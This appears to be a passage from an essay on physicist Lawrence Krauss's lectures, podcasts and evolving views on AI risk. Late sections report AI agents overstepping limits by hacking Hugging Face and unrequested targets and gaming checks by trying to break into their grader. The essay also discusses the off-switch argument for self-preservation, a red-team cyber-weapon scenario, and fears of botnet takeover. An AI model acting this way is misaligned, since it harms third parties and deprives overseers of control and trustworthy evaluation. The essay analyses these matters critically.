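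Later in November 2025 he started a course of 12 lectures, "A Dozen Lessons on Physics and Reality", based on classes he had taught to non-scientists at Yale and at the New College of the Humanities in London. The planned topics run from the scale of the universe through motion, gravity and quantum mechanics to the meaning of scientific truth. The second lecture, from January 2026, covers three tools that physicists use before they attempt an exact calculation: making rough estimates in powers of ten, as Krauss did for the *Star Trek* transporter; leaving out details that don't affect the answer; and dimensional analysis, or checking how a quantity depends on length, time and mass.

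A pendulum is the standard example of dimensional analysis. The time for one small swing might depend on the pendulum's length, its mass and the strength of gravity. Length is in metres and gravitational acceleration, g, is in metres per second squared, so the square root of length divided by g is in seconds. Mass can't affect the time, because no other quantity contains kilograms to cancel it out. A pendulum four times as long must therefore take twice as long to swing, a result that doesn't require solving an equation of motion. The method does not supply pure numbers, such as the factor of 2π in the full formula, so it gives 0.32 seconds for a one-metre pendulum, while the true time is 2.0 seconds.

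The foundation gives Krauss more freedom than ASU did, with fewer outside checks. At ASU he shared the cost and planning of many workshops with other departments. The ASU Origins Project (2011) listed a meeting of an external advisory board among its upcoming events, and the university could decline to renew his appointment, as it eventually did. What he said on stage was not peer reviewed, but workshop participants could correct one another. In March 2012, for example, Hölldobler could have corrected a psychologist who misused the example of ants.

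A podcast interview usually has no second specialist to challenge the first. When Krauss interviewed the conflict mediator Diana McLain Smith about political polarisation in a November 2025 episode, she was the only specialist in the subject. Hossenfelder is better placed to challenge him on physics, and in a February 2026 episode they disagreed about whether the "collapse" of a quantum state is a real physical process. They ended that episode with a study of lung tumours in mice and another on how dogs learn words, subjects in which neither of them is a specialist.

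## How Krauss came to comment on AI, and what he has said

Artificial intelligence is another subject outside Krauss's specialism, but he has discussed it publicly for more than a decade. He came to it through the Origins Project and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the wartime atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The Bulletin publishes the Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close humanity is to global catastrophe. The clock was originally about nuclear war, and the Bulletin later added climate change and new technologies. By 2017 Krauss chaired the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, a group of eminent scientists it consults about the clock.

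In April 2014, Krauss moderated a Great Debate on the future for the Origins Project's fifth anniversary. AI was one of several topics, which also included medicine and synthetic biology. *Origins event focuses on the future of humanity* (Greguska, 2014) lists seven panellists, including Richard Dawkins, Craig Venter and the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was the only AI researcher on the panel.

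### "What, Me Worry?"

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In *What, Me Worry?*, Krauss (2015) replied that he did not share most of the concerns and was excited by the prospect. Logistics aside, he could imagine no obstacle in principle to a truly self-aware machine.

To reassure people about AI, Krauss argued that they have let machines guide them for decades without losing control, because people set the conditions and write the initial algorithms. His examples were lifts, which are rudimentary computers that control how and when people reach their apartments, autopilots that guide aircraft, and cars that alert their owners when a service is due. He expected intelligent machines to be like helpful partners. In his view, any partnership means giving up some control, and people can end it if the losses outweigh the benefits.

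This is fine for lifts, whose rules an engineer wrote and can check. The AI systems of the 2020s get most of their behaviour from training on huge amounts of data, and their developers learn what the systems do largely by testing them. Ending the partnership could also be harder than Krauss assumed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if somebody switches it off. A capable enough machine would therefore have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, whatever its goal. Krauss doesn't answer this argument in his essay.

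Krauss advised particular caution about military command. He thought people dislike the idea of a machine in charge of nuclear weapons because they assume it would lack the intuition and personal communication that mattered in the Cuban missile crisis. But he argued that intuition comes from experience, which machines can have too. He concluded that with enough safeguards and redundancy, machines' decisions need not be worse than human ones, even in war. That is a surprisingly relaxed view for someone associated with the Doomsday Clock, and there have been very few nuclear crises from which humans or machines could gain such experience.

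AI's effect on science excited Krauss most. Physics students already left much of their algebra to software, and he wondered what machines would do once they could choose questions as well as answer them. He also wondered whether they would do physics the way people do, and when one would win a Nobel Prize.

### Ten terawatts against ten watts

Krauss did not expect any of this soon, and he supported that with a short calculation. A computer with the storage and processing capability of a human mind, built from the electronics of the time, would need more than 10 terawatts. That is within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. The brain needs about 10 watts, so the gap is

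10^13 W / 10 W = 10^12.

The work computers did per watt was doubling about every three years. At that rate, closing the gap would take 40 doublings (a factor of 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12) and 120 years, until about 2135. Krauss also thought it very unlikely that engineers could manage 40 doublings without fundamentally changing how computers compute.

The doubling time has held up well. On the Green500 list, which ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, the leading machine performed about 7 billion calculations per second per watt in mid-2015 and about 73 billion in late 2025. That is 3.4 doublings in a little over ten years, or one every three years.

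The 10 terawatts is much more doubtful. At the best efficiency of 2015, that much power would support 7 × 10^22 calculations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed estimates of the brain's computation for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 a second would be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10^21 would be needed. At 10^15, the most efficient machine of 2015 would have needed about 140 kilowatts. The gap is then a factor of 14,000, and closing it would take 14 doublings, or about 40 years instead of Krauss's 120.

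Thermodynamics also counts against the 10-terawatt figure. Krauss and Starkman had used the principle that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy in their 2004 paper on the limits of computation. At body temperature, that minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, so 10 watts can power at most about 3 × 10^21 erasures a second. If the brain works anything like an ordinary computer, it can't be performing 7 × 10^22 calculations a second. That number makes more sense as the rate needed to simulate a brain in great detail, with many calculations for each event in a neuron.

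A more basic problem is that most uses of AI don't require a machine as energy-efficient as a brain. A company can pay for more electricity. One Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 low-precision calculations a second on 700 watts. This doesn't make the chip as clever as a person, since the right software is a separate problem. So the calculation gives some reason to doubt that a detailed copy of a brain could run on as little power as a brain, but it is of very little use for forecasting when machines will do useful intellectual work. It has no bearing on consciousness, because nobody knows how much computation consciousness takes, or whether computation is sufficient for it.

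### Robots with consciences

Krauss made a similar case in the Big Think video *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking Fear a Robot Apocalypse*. The video is undated, but he mentions that his elevator example surprised somebody, so he probably recorded it after the Edge essay. He added that the highest forms of consciousness on Earth might one day not be purely biological, and that this was not necessarily bad. He said an intelligent machine would learn from experience as living things do, and he found it hard to believe that it would lack human characteristics such as empathy. Big Think summarised this as a reason to believe that robots will develop consciences.

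That doesn't follow from learning alone. A person who learns about other people can use that knowledge to comfort them or to swindle them. A machine's goals depend on what its training rewards, so Krauss needed a reason to expect the training to reward kindness, and he didn't offer one.

His practical advice was better. Musk and Hawking were friends of his, but he thought AI was far less powerful than people imagined, and remarked that robots couldn't even fold laundry. He thought the danger came mostly from people who overestimate their devices and so fail to control and monitor them. This is a sensible warning about, say, a driver who trusts a car's software too much, but it leaves out the opposite mistake, in which developers underestimate what a system can do.

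### Attackers and defenders at Arizona State

Around the time of the Edge essay, Krauss began planning a workshop on how AI might go wrong. He organised it with Horvitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn and Elon Musk provided funding. Krauss told Bloomberg, in a report carried by TechCentral, that some of the gloomier backers had found Horvitz's outlook too positive.

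About 40 scientists, security specialists and policy experts met at ASU from 24 to 26 February 2017. As homework, participants had submitted worst-case scenarios set 5 to 25 years in the future, using only technology that existed or looked possible. Those who submitted the winning scenarios led the sessions. In each, a red team of about four experts worked out the attack and a blue team of similar size tried to prevent it.

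Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led a session on a cyber weapon that hides itself, resists removal and spreads from its target to the wider internet. The precedent was Stuxnet, a computer virus that attacked Iran's nuclear programme and then escaped. The defending blue team argued that such an advanced weapon would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team answered that attackers could disguise this activity, for example by getting innocent people to play an addictive video game. John Launchbury of DARPA, the American defence research agency, thought the blue team had not done well.

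In another session, on stock-market manipulation, the blue team proposed recognising attackers from a database of known hacks, as antivirus software does. Michael Wellman, who had devised the scenario, thought this could be useful in finance. It would presumably work less well against new kinds of attack.

CSER, two of whose staff chaired sessions, reported that participants left with plans to explore where AI safety and cybersecurity overlap, and with ideas for regulating automated finance and healthcare. The weekend was too short to test any defences. Krauss said some of what he saw had informed his thinking about whether the Doomsday Clock should move closer to midnight. He also thought some apparent cataclysms might turn out to be "just fine".

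Krauss, Horvitz and Tallinn were due to speak on the Saturday evening at Gammage Auditorium, in a Great Debate subtitled "Who's in Control?". In ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?*, Krauss said that the aim was not to generate fear, because AI could be "a marvelous boon", but that "fortune favors the prepared mind". He used the same proverb in a short undated statement, Fulton Schools' *How Worried Should We Be About Artificial Intelligence?*, where he called AI both terrifying and exciting and named massive unemployment and sophisticated hacking as possible harms.

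Although Krauss and Tallinn worked together, they disagreed about the greatest existential risk to humanity, as Danaylov (2017) noted in *Theoretical Physicist Lawrence Krauss*, an interview published that May. Danaylov also disagreed with Tallinn. People who put AI first usually argue that most other disasters would leave survivors who could rebuild, while a machine much more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, might leave nobody able to rebuild. The obvious reply in 2017 was that thousands of nuclear weapons already existed and no such machine did. That is a good reason to worry more about nuclear war in the short term, but it doesn't settle which danger is greater over a century.

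### "Neither artificial nor intelligent"

Krauss was still unimpressed after chatbots came into everyday use. In Blaze News' *'Neither artificial nor intelligent'* (2025), he said the title described AI "at this point" and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a long way off. He did not define AGI, which usually means AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He said chatbots "beautifully regurgitate" what they find online.

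Krauss was more worried about jobs. He expected AI to displace many workers while the money went to a few very rich individuals and companies, whose systems would be far ahead of everyone else's. He thought the technology would be fine if the gains were spread widely, but he suspected they would not be. His remedy was education that put less emphasis on facts and more on searching critically and telling truth from fiction.

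Calling AI unintelligent is consistent with expecting it to take people's jobs. Employers care whether a machine does the work, and a machine could do much of it without being sentient or matching people at everything. But critical thinking does little to solve the problem Krauss described, because a well-educated person can still lose a job to a cheaper machine, and who gets the profits depends on ownership, taxes and bargaining power.

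That November, Krauss returned to a question from his Edge essay in a conversation with the cosmologist Brian Keating. They discussed whether AI could ever truly discover new laws of physics, according to the notes for the *Krauss* episode of Into the Impossible.

### The podcast turns to AI

AI came up repeatedly in Krauss's 2026 podcast conversations with Sabine Hossenfelder, *What's New in Science With Sabine and Lawrence*. In February they discussed claims that machines had proved famous open problems in mathematics. Krauss divided the subject into hype, rediscovery and possible real changes in how mathematicians search for results. He had reason to raise rediscovery, because in October 2025 an OpenAI executive had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found solutions that others had already published.

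In April Krauss described a discovery in materials physics that he thought might help with heat generation in computers, which he called perhaps the biggest problem in AI. He was still thinking about power consumption, as he had been in 2015. He also told the story of Sid Sijbrandij, a billionaire software executive with inoperable spinal cancer, who assembled a team that used extensive diagnostics, AI data mining and vaccines designed for his genetic makeup. According to Krauss's notes to the episode, Sijbrandij had been free of cancer for a year. Krauss took this as a sign of what AI and genetic medicine might do together. The case is encouraging, but we can't tell how much AI contributed from one patient who tried many things at once.

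The September episode followed two much bigger pieces of news. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can. Under a smooth external force, a fluid that starts at rest can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Another 17 hours went into writing and verifying a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

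In show notes published by the Origins Project Foundation, Krauss wrote that he and Hossenfelder had tried to "deconstruct the hype" around this "highly touted" solution. It's hard to see much hype in the result itself, which the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called a milestone in the history of mathematics. The proof also quickly made Krauss's remark about regurgitation outdated, since there was no published solution for the agents to repeat.

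Krauss had been curious in 2015 about AI choosing its own questions, but OpenAI's staff chose this one. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof, and passed useful ideas between groups. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes.

### A change of mind in September?

The other news was that OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack. They had also tried to break into the system that was grading them. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

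The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is close to the scenario Fisher presented in Arizona, and 2026 falls within the workshop's range of 5 to 25 years. The main difference is that Fisher's weapon had human attackers behind it. The incident also weakens Krauss's 2015 argument that people keep control because they create the conditions and the initial algorithms, since OpenAI had created both. But it supports his advice about monitoring in the Big Think video.

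Amodei was also worried because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who had helped pay for the 2017 workshop, backed the call for a slowdown. Krauss's show notes inaccurately describe the essay as an argument for a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

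Krauss's position shifted back and forth that summer. On 9 August he suggested in his newsletter that AI and nuclear weapons might not be the most immediate threats to civilisation. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he asked in *Critical Mass* whether AI now had to be "actively policed or stopped". He wrote that he had long been sceptical that AI would destroy civilisation, but that two recent results from Anthropic pointed to a need for something more. By 23 September, when the podcast episode appeared, he was calmer again. The episode's notes distinguish real concerns from imaginary ones and conclude that things are "neither as bad, nor as good as they might seem".

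Some people who build these systems are much more worried. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic and is quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend.

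Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement that nobody has a good way to check. Krauss's "neither as bad, nor as good" is even harder to check because it doesn't indicate how likely a disaster is. The limited damage at Hugging Face supports Krauss's calmer view of that attack, but it isn't much reassurance about what more capable agents would do if they behaved the same way, which is Amodei's worry.
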